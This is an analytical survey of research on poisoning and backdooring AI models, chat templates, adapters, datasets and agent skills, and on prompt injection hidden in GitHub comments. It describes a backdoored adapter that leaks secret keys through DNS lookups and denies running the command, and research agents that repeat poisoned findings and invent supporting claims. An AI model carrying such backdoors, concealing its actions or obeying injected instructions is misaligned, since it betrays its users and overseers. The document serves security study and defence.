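| Edited model | Chosen output reappeared when retested | Average KL divergence | Same most likely next token |
|---|---|---|---|
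| Phi-2 | Yes | 0.000015 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.133 | 87.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 4.678 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 0.124 | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 0.224 | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | No | 0.0025 | 98.2% |

Phi-2 is the only one of the six models with both a working backdoor and almost no change in normal behavior. The edit to Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity on the test prompts from 33 to almost 10,900, a change any user would notice. Even for Phi-2, the test of normal behavior used only eight prompts. The model's next-token predictions hardly changed on those texts, but the test didn't measure whether it still answers questions or writes code as well as before.

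Tanveer tried the method on 18 models from 14 architecture families, ranging from 124 million to 31 billion parameters. Eight produced the exact output at the standard edit size, and two more did when Tanveer allowed larger edits. Gemma-2, which was not among those ten, produced it with three of four triggers in a follow-up test. These counts come mostly from single runs, at least one of which stopped early, and a run counted if the output appeared even once. They show that the method can work on many kinds of model, but they don't measure attack success rates as the template study does.

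A single word does no harm, so Tanveer also tried a longer output, a request to run a tool, which was harder to produce. Three of ten models produced the exact request, and Phi-2 had still not done so after 10,000 rounds. Even a correct request does nothing unless the surrounding software carries it out.

The edits were also fragile. When Tanveer rounded the weights to lower precision, all three models in the table that had reproduced the exact output stopped doing so. Someone who quantized such a model to run on home computers might therefore disable the backdoor by accident. However, the rounding only imitated quantization, and an attacker could look for an edit that survives quantization.

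### An add-on adapter that leaks secrets

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Most adapters are made with a method called LoRA, which trains only these extra weights. People share adapters because they are much smaller than full models. A user can load an adapter alongside the original model or merge the two permanently. A separate adapter is easier to inspect and remove than an edit to the original weights, but merging takes that advantage away.

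In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Haryati and Zychlinski of the software security company JFrog built a harmful adapter for Qwen3-8B. They trained it in about three hours on a single Apple computer, using 1,847 example conversations. In some examples, the model had access to a shell, a tool for running commands on a computer, and began its first reply with one particular command. In others, it had no shell or the conversation was already under way, and it simply answered. The trigger was therefore having a shell at the start of a conversation, so no user had to type a special phrase.

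The command reads a secret key from the computer's settings, such as one for a paid online service, and sends it out hidden in domain name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's numerical address. Many developers run agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts internet access, but leave these lookups working because so much software needs them. After the command runs, the model answers the user's question without mentioning what it did.

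The researchers tested the adapter with five formats for requesting tools, each under nine conditions. The model issued the command in all 40 combinations that had a shell and in none of the five that didn't. In 15 of the 40, there was either no key to steal or no way to send it, so the command failed without the user noticing. In a separate test that blocked all network traffic except domain name lookups, the key still got out in five of six formats.

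System prompts telling the model not to run commands had no effect in any of 20 trials. The model never disclosed the command when the researchers asked it directly what it had run. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never attempted the leak in 24 trials.

The model passed 12 of 12 simple chat and coding tasks with the adapter and 11 of 12 without it. Twelve tasks are too few to reveal a small loss of ability, but a developer trying out the model wouldn't notice one either. Someone testing it in an ordinary chat window would see no bad behavior, because the model would have no access to a shell. The researchers used a fake key in the experiment. They used only one model, so they could not say whether the same training works as well on larger ones. They could stop the leak simply by allowing lookups only for approved domains.

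Haryati and Zychlinski describe several other backdoored agents. Bhanu Pallakonda and colleagues trained models that behaved normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, the models added a credential-stealing call to at least 99.6% of requests. The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. Whenever a trigger phrase appeared, the model made OpenAI's coding agent Codex download and run a script that stole files containing secrets. Hongyi Liu and colleagues had shown in 2024 that backdoored adapters can spread as people merge them and upload the results.

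### Why a safe file format does not help

Haryati and Zychlinski's adapter uses the safetensors format, which does stop load-time attacks, because a file in that format holds only numbers.

A model's learned behavior appears when it uses its weights to calculate the next word. The weights that make Qwen3-8B name the capital of France and the weights that make it leak a key are all numbers, and the harmful command is not stored as a program anywhere in the file. The model writes the command as text, and the agent software runs it like any other command the model requests.

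Templates raise a similar problem. In 2024 Patrick Peng reported that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, would execute harmful code hidden in a template. Its developers fixed this by restricting what a template can do to the computer. But a fully updated library will still let a template add a sentence to the prompt, because templates are meant to add text to prompts.

### What the victim has to do

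All four studies assume that the victim has already chosen the attacker's file, and none measured how often that would happen. Most uploads to the Hub reach very few people, so an unknown uploader may wait a long time for a victim.

Fogel and colleagues make the most ordinary assumption, that the victim downloads a compact version of a well-known model from a community uploader and never compares its template with the original.

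Tanveer assumes the attacker is a dishonest maintainer, has taken over a publisher's account, or can swap the file during the download. Hijacking an account would be harder than creating one, but the hijacked account would already have an audience. Checking the file's hash against one posted on the same page would not reveal the tampering, because the attacker could change both.

Arif and colleagues assume that a developer copies the wrapper and metadata from a demonstration app or notebook. The developer could take the model itself from a trusted source and still be affected.

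Haryati and Zychlinski's attack requires the most from the victim's setup. The agent must run the model's first command without asking for approval, the secret key must be accessible, and domain name lookups must reach the public internet. The researchers consider this setup a common default for agents but did not survey how common it is.

The farm-advice app from the earlier example has no shell, so the leaking adapter would do nothing there. But an edited template could work as soon as a farmer typed the trigger, and the hobbyist who made the compact version could choose a trigger word that farmers often use.

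## Tests run on live public repositories

Some testers have placed flawed or misleading items on public systems to learn whether anyone would use an attacker's file or whether a reviewer or moderator would stop it first. The oldest case in this section concerns ordinary software rather than AI.

### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can email its developers a proposed change, called a patch, which experienced developers known as maintainers review before accepting. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether a contributor could hide a security flaw in a patch that looked like a useful fix. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". The hidden flaw could be, for example, a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

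The basic facts come from the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The university's team sent four patches between August 9 and August 21, one of which was valid. None got past review. The maintainers had not agreed to take part and did not know about the study. It wasted their time, and a flawed patch could have put people who run Linux at risk if it had been accepted.

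Three flawed patches are too few to estimate how often reviewers miss a planted flaw. The university also did not say whether reviewers spotted the flaws or the researchers withdrew the patches, and only reviewers spotting them would be evidence that review works.

According to the researchers, the university's institutional review board, which vets research on people, examined the procedure and decided that it was not human research. The researchers argued that they were studying how a community handles patches, not how individuals behave. This distinction is hard to maintain, since a community handles a patch only when a particular person reads it.

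In April 2021, after Minnesota sent five more patches, senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university from contributing and planned to remove everything its members had ever sent. The university later described the five patches as superfluous and poor, but as honest work from a different project. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* reports that the researchers counted 190 other patches that the kernel developers were removing and rechecking, almost 50 for each patch in the study. The developers found that the vast majority of the university's accepted patches had been sent in good faith.

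The researchers apologized in an open letter, writing that it was "hurtful to the community to make it a subject of our research". University leaders ended this line of work and began an investigation. In May the University of Minnesota apologized again, calling the project "inappropriately designed", and said it had not affected any other open-source software.

### Buying the web addresses behind a dataset

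In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who made the Wikipedia estimate mentioned earlier, studied two ways to change a dataset that other people had already published.

The first attack targets image datasets that are lists of web addresses with captions. Developers have to download the images from those addresses themselves. Months or years after someone compiles the list, some of the website names in it expire, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers called this a split-view attack because the person who compiled the list saw one picture and a developer who downloads from it later sees another.

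The second attack, called frontrunning, targets Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site rather than the live version. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot program will reach an article can make a malicious edit just before it does. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot still contains it.

The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets, LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. Their estimate for Wikipedia was the 6.5% mentioned earlier. These figures describe the web in 2022 and 2023, and dataset owners have had time to respond since.

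The researchers stopped both attacks before any step that could cause harm. They bought some of the expired domain names and counted the download requests that arrived, but did not serve altered pictures. For Wikipedia, they studied records of past edits and snapshots and made no malicious edits. The developers whose programs contacted the purchased addresses had not agreed to take part, but the purchase deprived them of nothing because the addresses were already dead.

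This showed that people were still downloading images from addresses that a stranger could buy. It could not show what the images would have done to a model. The researchers informed the dataset maintainers and suggested inexpensive defenses. One is to publish a hash of each image with its address so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed, though they would also discard images that site owners had innocently resized.

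### Borrowed names

Several testers have instead relied on a name that people already trust. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security uploaded an altered language model to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, a misspelling of the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they started from the group's own model, GPT-J-6B, and changed a single fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin when asked who first set foot on the moon.

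They used a published editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It takes the weights of one layer of the model, a matrix W, and replaces them with

W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are two vectors. The program calculates v so that the layer reacts strongly to the phrase being edited, and u so that this reaction leads to the new answer. Other phrases have little in common with v, so the model's response to them hardly changes.

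The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1% on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark. Huynh and Hardouin took this as evidence that benchmarks would not catch the edit. They are probably right, but ToxiGen is a weak test because it has nothing to do with space history.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done. By then people had downloaded the model more than 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The model's page only partly disclosed the nature of the upload. It warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false answer.

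Nobody outside Mithril had agreed to the test. Daniel Huynh, its chief executive, told Vice that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said it would upload the model. Hugging Face's head of communications replied that intentionally deceptive content breaks its rules, and called Mithril's framing an advertisement. Mithril was developing a product to certify how a model had been trained.

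Huynh thought that the people who downloaded the model almost certainly knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. If so, nobody was harmed, but the test revealed nothing about whether real users would fall for the misspelled name. If Huynh was wrong, the company had given a rigged model to unsuspecting users, and the download count could be some evidence about them. The test did show that someone could edit a fact in a model, publish it under a lookalike name, and keep it online until they confessed.

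Mithril then directed people who wanted to test the model to a copy under its own name. In September 2025 Hugging Face's *Mithril Security* page still listed that copy, alongside a model called falcon-7b-backdoor.

A misspelled name catches only people who mistype or misread it. A security tester who goes by 5stars217 found that creating an organization account in a company's name worked better. 5stars217's *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (March 2024) reviews methods first disclosed in 2023. Any Hugging Face user could create an organization with any unused name, whatever the user's email address. The site then emailed invitations to the company's employees on the impostor's behalf, and these looked official because they came from Hugging Face.

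Some employees found the organization without an invitation and asked to join. The tester let them in with permission to upload, and some created repositories there. Whoever controls the organization can read and change everything in it, so an attacker could wait for an employee to upload a genuine model and then add harmful code to a file that colleagues already trusted.

The tester says the methods were for bug bounties and red-teaming, but does not say which of the target companies, if any, had invited such tests. Employees who joined could not have agreed in advance, since the test depended on their believing that the organization was genuine. The post shows that the trick worked on some people, but not how often, because it does not include the number of people who joined or companies involved. The tester suggests fixes, such as requiring an organization's creator to have an email address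 at the matching company.

The most damaging item in any of these cases was a set of packages aimed at Cursor, an AI coding tool, which came to light on January 8, 2025 on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Their publisher had used an email address belonging to the security company Snyk. Gooding (2025) reports in *The Risks of Misguided Research in Supply Chain Security* that the packages collected environment variables from any computer that installed them and sent these to the publisher's servers. Programs read these settings when they run, and they often include passwords and access keys.

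Snyk told reporters that it was researching dependency confusion, an attack that exploits the simple names companies often give their internal packages. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, a badly configured installer may fetch that one instead. A Cursor developer said that the company had not hired Snyk, and that the names belonged to extensions Cursor bundles with its product and never uploads to any registry. If that is right, the packages may have had little chance of reaching their target, but anyone else who installed one would still have sent their secrets to an outsider.

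Snyk apologized to Cursor. Gooding writes for Socket, a competitor of Snyk, so she has a commercial reason to be harsh, but her main criticism is sound. The packages could have shown that they had been installed by reporting something harmless. She contrasts Snyk with Alex Birsan, who demonstrated the attack in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. Birsan said each company had given permission through either a private agreement or a public bug bounty program.

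### Names that AI agents get wrong

AI agents also mistake one name for another, and their mistakes are more predictable than people's. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) showed how an attacker could register those wrong names in advance.

When a user tells a coding agent to "clone librepods", the agent needs the project's full GitHub address, which includes the owner's account name. A model can recall the owner of a famous old project from its training data. Six models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of queries about five projects created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4% of queries about ten popular projects created in 2025. The models often gave the project's name as the owner's name, and frequently no such account existed, so anyone could have registered it.

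Assistants made similar errors with skills, which are folders of instructions and code that give an AI assistant a new ability. One skill on the marketplace ClawHub, skill-vetter, had 212,000 installations. When the researchers asked the assistant OpenClaw to install it, the assistant dropped the word "skill" and asked for "vetter", a name nobody had registered, in 38 of 40 trials. Across 14 skills, it asked for an unregistered name in 127 of 140 trials.

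The researchers obtained approval from their university's ethics board and then registered the wrong names on ClawHub. Under each name they published a copy of the genuine skill, so an outsider who arrived by mistake would get the skill they wanted. They added the harmful instructions only to copies on their own machine, and they removed all the registered skills at the end. They describe the same procedure for GitHub, where they registered the account librepods and put a copy of the genuine project in it. They kept that copy private except during tests and eventually deleted it.

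According to the paper's ethics section, the researchers altered only downloaded files, but according to its account of the GitHub experiment, they briefly filled the registered repository with the harmful instructions. If the second account is correct, someone else's agent could have copied those instructions during the test. The repository was private between experiments, so any exposure would have been short, but agents were very likely to guess its address.

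With the harmful instructions in place, attacks on six coding assistants succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the attack. For three assistants that install skills, the range was 40% to 100%. In one attack, the agent ran a script that collected access-key files, which the researchers had filled with fake keys, and sent them to the researchers' server.

Because the public copies were harmless, the researchers could not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have detected harmful ones. They acknowledge this, and cite other work in which simple tricks got past such scanners. ClawHub replied that registering a name was not enough for an attack, since its security reviews block harmful releases, but that it was considering reserving the riskiest names. GitHub replied that creating a repository under an available name is expected behavior and not a security risk. Cursor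 said its bug bounty did not cover such reports.

The researchers report approval from their ethics board but mention none from the platforms or from the people whose skills they copied. They told the affected companies about their findings before publication. The risk to outsiders was small because anyone who installed a copy got working software, though from an account that had no reason to keep it up to date.

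For most of the GitHub tests, the researchers ran the agents, recorded the command each one wrote to copy a repository, and checked whether the account in that command existed. They could do this without registering anything, and only the final trials required an actual repository at the address.

### A poisoned dataset that nobody has confirmed

The Gupta Log's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*, a blog post from May 2026, describes a scheme similar to the feed seller's. The writer reports uploading 1,050 snippets of Python code to Hugging Face in October 2025, with a description copied from a popular dataset. Fifty of the snippets contained a function that ran any text it received as a command if the text included a particular comment. The writer reports 2,400 downloads in six months and no complaints. In April 2026 the writer told Hugging Face, which removed the dataset within 48 hours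 but had no way to notify the people who had downloaded it.

The only evidence for this is the writer's word. The dataset is gone, the picture in the post is an AI-generated mockup, and no other source confirms the upload or the exchange with Hugging Face. The monthly download figures add up to 2,400, but invented figures could easily be made to do the same.

Some of the technical claims are also wrong or doubtful. The writer says that Hugging Face's load_dataset function runs code from a dataset by default. Older versions of the library could run a script supplied with a dataset, but version 4.0 removed that ability in July 2025, three months before the reported upload. The writer also says that Hugging Face does not scan datasets for malicious code. The site's malware scanner does cover datasets, but it would not have caught these snippets, so this error does not undermine the main story.

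Even if everything happened as described, the test could not show that the poison worked. The writer did not train a model on the dataset and does not know whether anyone else did. Fifty examples is at the low end of what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which tested a different kind of backdoor. The download count is also weak evidence, because automated programs and repeat visits can raise it. If true, the story would show that a dataset with 50 dangerous rows can stay on the site until its uploader reports it.

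The writer calls this a test of infrastructure and not of users, but it put users at risk. Some people who downloaded the data may have trained models on it and shared those models, and they cannot learn about the problem from the page because it no longer exists.

### Keeping the harmful copy private

Other researchers have studied similar questions without exposing anyone. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) tested load-time attacks in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. They downloaded 4,023 of the most popular model repositories on Hugging Face and added code to their own copies of the files. The code only created a text file containing the word HACKED. If that file appeared when they loaded the model, the attack had worked.

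The attack worked on 10,096 of the 10,528 files the researchers tried, or 96%. Of these, 1,906 were in two formats where the hidden code runs only if the victim is persuaded to run it or to use a loading script that the attacker supplies. In the other 8,190, the code runs as soon as someone opens the file. Most failures happened because the researchers' computer lacked a software library the model needed.

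The researchers uploaded the altered files to a private repository that only they could open, to see whether Hugging Face's scanner would flag them. Fogel and colleagues put their poisoned chat templates on the public site, then removed them. A private upload is enough to test a scanner if the site scans private and public files the same way, but it can't show whether people would choose the file or report it.

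Casey and colleagues also examined models that other people published, and found 14 that were harmful or behaved as if they were. One only printed "pwnd!", one listed the files in a folder, and three opened a web browser and displayed a message. These look like tests or pranks. The other nine gave someone remote control of the computer, and it is harder to guess who made those. 5stars217 believes bug bounty hunters and red-teamers made many of the malicious models on the site. If so, undeclared tests are making real attacks harder to count.

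The second contained design comes from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, July 2026). The researchers gave coding agents ordinary-looking projects and asked them to install the packages each project needed. The setup instructions contained traps, such as a misspelled package name or a direction to fetch packages from an untrusted server. The researchers ran that server on their own computer and uploaded nothing to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Their test package recorded the names of environment variables but not their contents, whereas Snyk's packages had collected the contents and sent them over the internet.

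The agents usually noticed bad package names but rarely bad package sources. When the project's list of required packages contained a misspelled name, all nine combinations of agent software and model caught it in every run. When the instructions pointed to a package server on the local machine, they caught the problem in only 17 of 90 runs.

In a further test, the researchers gave the same server a temporary public web address so that it would look to the agents like an outside website. The agents caught the problem in 30 of 90 runs, which suggests that some of them had assumed the local address was a developer's private copy. The public address also made the test slightly less contained than the ethics section suggests, which describes a server available only on the local machine. A stranger could have reached the server only by guessing the address or finding it by chance, and would have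 found a package that logged a few names.

Bagmar and Saraf did not test people, so they cannot say whether agents are more careless than the developers they replace. They also could not measure how often a trap like theirs would reach a real project, because they wrote all the projects themselves. Snyk's test, run without Cursor's permission, might have shown whether Cursor's own systems would install an outside package.

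The third design comes closest to testing an open data repository without using one. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) asked whether AI agents doing research would find a poisoned dataset online and treat it as reliable. The agent downloads the data and analyzes it to answer a question, whereas in the other poisoning cases the data is used for training.

The researchers took real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of driverless cars, and altered copies to support a false conclusion. They put the copies in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. A program between each agent and these sites changed the sites' replies so that the private datasets appeared public. The agents could also find the genuine datasets. One researcher altered the data, and another wrote the agents'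 instructions without knowing what the changes were, so that the instructions would not accidentally favor the altered copies.

The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In just under half of the runs, the final report included the false findings with no warning. The agents flagged a problem in 6% of runs and usually attributed it to an honest mistake.

| Agent and model | Accepted the false findings without a warning | Flagged a problem with the data |
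|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 31.3% | 11.3% |

Some agents added to the deception. One claimed that the poisoned study had been registered in advance, which is a mark of careful research, though the dataset contained no such claim. Others doubted the genuine dataset because the poisoned one contained criticism of its methods.

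The researchers then told the agents to check each dataset's origins, look for odd statistics, compare it with related data and consider whether someone had manipulated it. With these instructions, the agents never produced the false findings without a warning, and they flagged a problem in 77% of runs. When told only to behave like rigorous scientists, the agents were still fully deceived in about 17% of runs.

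The private repositories kept the false data away from the public, but this also meant that no moderator or user could report the datasets. A new upload from an unknown account might also appear lower in an ordinary search than it did in the researchers' program, which would make the 84% too high. But an attacker could inflate a dataset's download count to make it look popular, which Gyevnár and colleagues did not try.

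The experiment also had no human scientist reviewing the agent's reports. In practice, somebody would read a report before publishing it and might notice a result that contradicted earlier work. About 223 reports contained false findings and no warning, but the experiment could not measure how many of them a scientist would have caught.

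## Surveys of what public repositories contain

Some researchers search what other people have already published instead of uploading anything themselves. This puts no outsider at risk and can cover millions of items. Casey and colleagues found their 14 harmful models this way. The hard part is deciding which suspicious items are attacks, because a researcher's demonstration can contain the same code as a criminal's attack.

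### JFrog's hundred models

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported that it scanned new models on Hugging Face several times a day for code that runs when someone loads the file. According to its report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, about 100 models carried "real, harmful payloads", not counting false positives. A payload is the part of a malicious file that does the damage.

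According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item on the scan, 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch, and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another machine-learning library. JFrog considered these two kinds of model the riskiest because they are popular and people have published ways to make them run code.

According to JFrog's own post, most of the "malicious" payloads behind the figure of 100 came from researchers or bug bounty hunters who wanted to show that they could run code. One payload only opened the calculator on Mac. HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, also describes most of the models as apparently harmless demonstrations. JFrog told the reporter by email that ten were different, and the article calls those ten truly malicious. The scan's count is therefore 100 or ten, depending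 on whether the demonstrations are included.

Even the ten are doubtful cases. The model JFrog studied most closely was uploaded by a new user called baller423. It opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the victim's computer, to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network. After the model was deleted, JFrog found the same payload under another account, star23, this time connecting to a data center. That model's page told people not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers had made both models.

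JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer with fake secrets on it, and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but nobody sent a command. This is consistent with either a criminal who had lost interest or a researcher who never meant to use the connection.

A reverse shell to a working address is dangerous to anyone who loads the file, whoever made the model. Users reported another of star23's models as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it. JFrog argues that researchers should not publish working exploits, and it faults these uploads for connecting to a real address. But JFrog had uploaded its own test model, which got past Hugging Face's scanner and had no warning on its page. A similar survey by another company could easily have counted JFrog as an attacker.

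Also in 2024, Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a tool for detecting malicious code on model hubs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, MalHug traces data from where it enters a program to any function that could do harm with it. This is more precise than searching for dangerous functions by name, since many legitimate programs contain them. However, MalHug can find only the patterns its developers specified, and it can't determine why someone wrote the code.

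### Why "unsafe" does not mean malicious

Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, has published much larger numbers. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the company had examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them.

These totals are probably a year older than the article. Nguyen and colleagues report 4 million scans, covering 1.4 million repositories, as of April 2025. Hugging Face had a little over 2 million models that year, so the "four million models" must count some models more than once. If the 51,700 models came from those 1.4 million repositories, the scanner had flagged nearly 4% of the repositories.

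Nguyen and colleagues drew their own sample from the same company's database in January 2026 and got 16,977 flagged models. The larger total includes issues that were only suspicious, which may explain part of the difference.

Most of these flags concern what a file could do when someone opens it. Nguyen and colleagues looked up the recorded threats for 289 flagged models that developers were using in Python programs. For 237 models, loading the file could run code, and for 59, using the model could do so, with some models in both groups. A pickle file can raise such a flag without containing anything harmful.

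The most widely used flagged models also look more like ordinary releases than traps. Apart from Hugging Face's own test file, the one developers referred to most often was a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which appeared in 449 GitHub repositories. The flagged model with the most descendants was YOLO11, an object detector in the account of its maker, Ultralytics. Someone may have hidden something harmful in these files, but the study reports no victims, and its authors warn that automatically generated labels may be unreliable.

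The study is better evidence of how careless downloaders are. Of the 16,977 flagged models, 3,757 appeared in at least one GitHub project, and 657 appeared in apps running on Hugging Face's own site. The researchers also examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model through one of five common libraries. All but one used a loading method that left the program open to the reported threat. In 261 of those, the library offered a protection that the developer had left off or disabled. An attacker could exploit this carelessness, but the study does not show that attackers are common.

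### Models that need their own code

Some models need extra code from their repository to load, usually because they have an unusual design. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted such models on five hubs. The study included a repository if its publisher had tagged it as containing custom code or if it held a Python file with one of several names that suggest custom code. The count therefore probably includes some models that would load without the code.

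They then identified 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files in these repositories that could run during loading. They searched these files using 7,657 published rules for YARA, a tool that looks for strings and byte sequences typical of known malware.

| Hub | Model repositories | With custom code | Share of those that matched a YARA rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 6.98% |
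| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 11.53% |

Rules for detecting signs of malware matched files in 2,562 repositories on Hugging Face, but 82.5% of the matches there came from a rule that recognizes a file format for 3D drawings. These matches are presumably accidental, since the files were Python code. The next most common rules look for code that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine. Malware does this to avoid analysis, but ordinary software has reasons to do it too. Siddiq and colleagues accept that the matches are not clear evidence of malware.

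They also tried four scanners, either ones Hugging Face uses or similar ones, and none found anything in the code that runs during loading. This is only weak evidence that the code is safe, because those scanners mainly inspect model files, not the Python code beside them.

Other tools looked for programming mistakes and found many, most of them minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of one tool's findings were uses of the assert statement, a harmless-looking check that stops the program if a condition is false. The survey therefore gives a fairly good count of the repositories whose code a downloader has to trust, about 46,000, but hardly any information about how many of them contain malicious code.

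### Malicious skills for AI agents

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 agent skills in January 2026 from two community registries that index skills on GitHub. They narrowed these down in stages and ran the suspicious ones.

The researchers first searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords, and used a language model to check the instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment stocked with fake keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented website. Two researchers then reviewed those 762 separately, agreed on 94.5% of cases, and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original sample. The registries later removed all 157.

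Earlier methods gave far higher figures. One study flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and a scanner from the network company Cisco rated 10.7% as critical. Liu and colleagues examined the Cisco scanner's false alarms. It had flagged a standard Python function for preparing text searches because the name resembled that of a dangerous function. It had also flagged example commands in documentation and treated a routine command for clearing temporary files as destructive.

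A few people published most of the 157 confirmed malicious skills. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them, disguising each as a tool for a different brand and using the same 26 lines of text in all of them. The publisher promised that these skills would never transmit the user's credentials, but they installed a program from a remote server.

Liu and colleagues report that 99.6% of the skills their method calls malicious really are. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because they tested the method on 150 malicious skills from their own confirmed set and 150 harmless ones that had matched no suspicious pattern. The test left out difficult cases, such as password managers and tools for authorized security testing, which behave suspiciously for good reasons.

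The number of attacks they missed is much less certain. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the 60-second run had not set off. They classed another 1.9% as attacks that unfold over several sessions. If the 93.2% rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 3,850 of them are dormant malicious skills, some 25 times the number confirmed. But they also report that most of the 605 skills that looked suspicious when run, and that the reviewers then cleared, were harmless tools, which is hard to reconcile with the 93.2% rate. The 157 confirmed skills are probably a fair minimum, and the true total could be anywhere between that and several thousand.

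### Hidden messages to AI agents on GitHub

AI agents now sort bug reports and review code on GitHub. HTML comments are invisible on the displayed page, but an agent that receives the raw text also reads the comments, so attackers can use them for prompt injection.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), proposed code changes and comments, mostly from between August 2025 and September 2026. About 4.9 million contained hidden text. Two language models, used in turn, narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent. In 7,890 of them, the people posting had not written the hidden text. It came entirely from a form that the project supplied and GitHub copied into every new post. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281.

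| Purpose of the hidden text | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request that the AI reviewer write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | An order not to edit a section reserved for humans |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A fake instruction to reveal access keys |

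A project's owners, members or regular leaders wrote 94% of the coordinating messages, while outsiders wrote most of the 43 attacks. Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal secrets, 16 to use the agent for some side job, and eight to make it give a false verdict, for instance that a report had already passed review. In one case, a user of a small game bot hid a request for the coding agent to award them a million points and keep this secret from reviewers. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to six large technology companies.

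One account posted 11 of the 43 attacks, all on the same day and in its own repositories. These 11 attacks contained instructions for any agent that took up the task to give the account's other projects a star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like".

The human review mattered most for attacks. The second language model had labeled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 were. Reviewers found the other 11 among items it had put in a milder category. An automated count would have been more than 20 times too high. Reviewers never saw messages that either model had dismissed, so they could not catch any attacks among them. The survey also left out instructions that were not hidden.

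The researchers had first searched a month of GitHub text for typical phrases. After they removed posts by project owners and the output of AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defenses against it, and 53 were ordinary English that happened to match.

### Counting tests as attacks

Nakibly and Babo state explicit rules for handling researchers' tests, so readers can see how much the rules matter. They excluded tests that people ran on their own projects, as well as 11 declared security tests that could do no harm, such as those that sent data to an address that cannot receive any. But they counted a message as an attack if it told the agent to run commands and was merely labeled a test, because any attacker can add that label.

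They also counted six messages that sent data to services which record incoming requests. Security researchers use these services to prove that an attack worked, but the services can also receive real secrets, and criminals can use them too. Several of the attacks targeted projects with public bug bounties. The accounts behind the attacks had existed for a median of 2.8 years, which suggests that most were not throwaways. An established researcher would have an account that old, but a patient attacker might too.

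Leaving out the six messages would reduce the count to 37, and adding the 11 declared tests would raise it to 54. That range is fairly narrow compared with JFrog's figures, which differ by a factor of ten depending on whether they include demonstrations.

A survey that counts every test as an attack overstates the number of criminals and makes a hub look more dangerous the more researchers test it. Excluding everything that resembles a test can miss real attacks, since an attacker can write "for research only" on a model's page. Nakibly and Babo mostly counted items by the harm they could do, which avoids guessing what the creator intended. The resulting count includes some hazards created by people who were trying to improve security.

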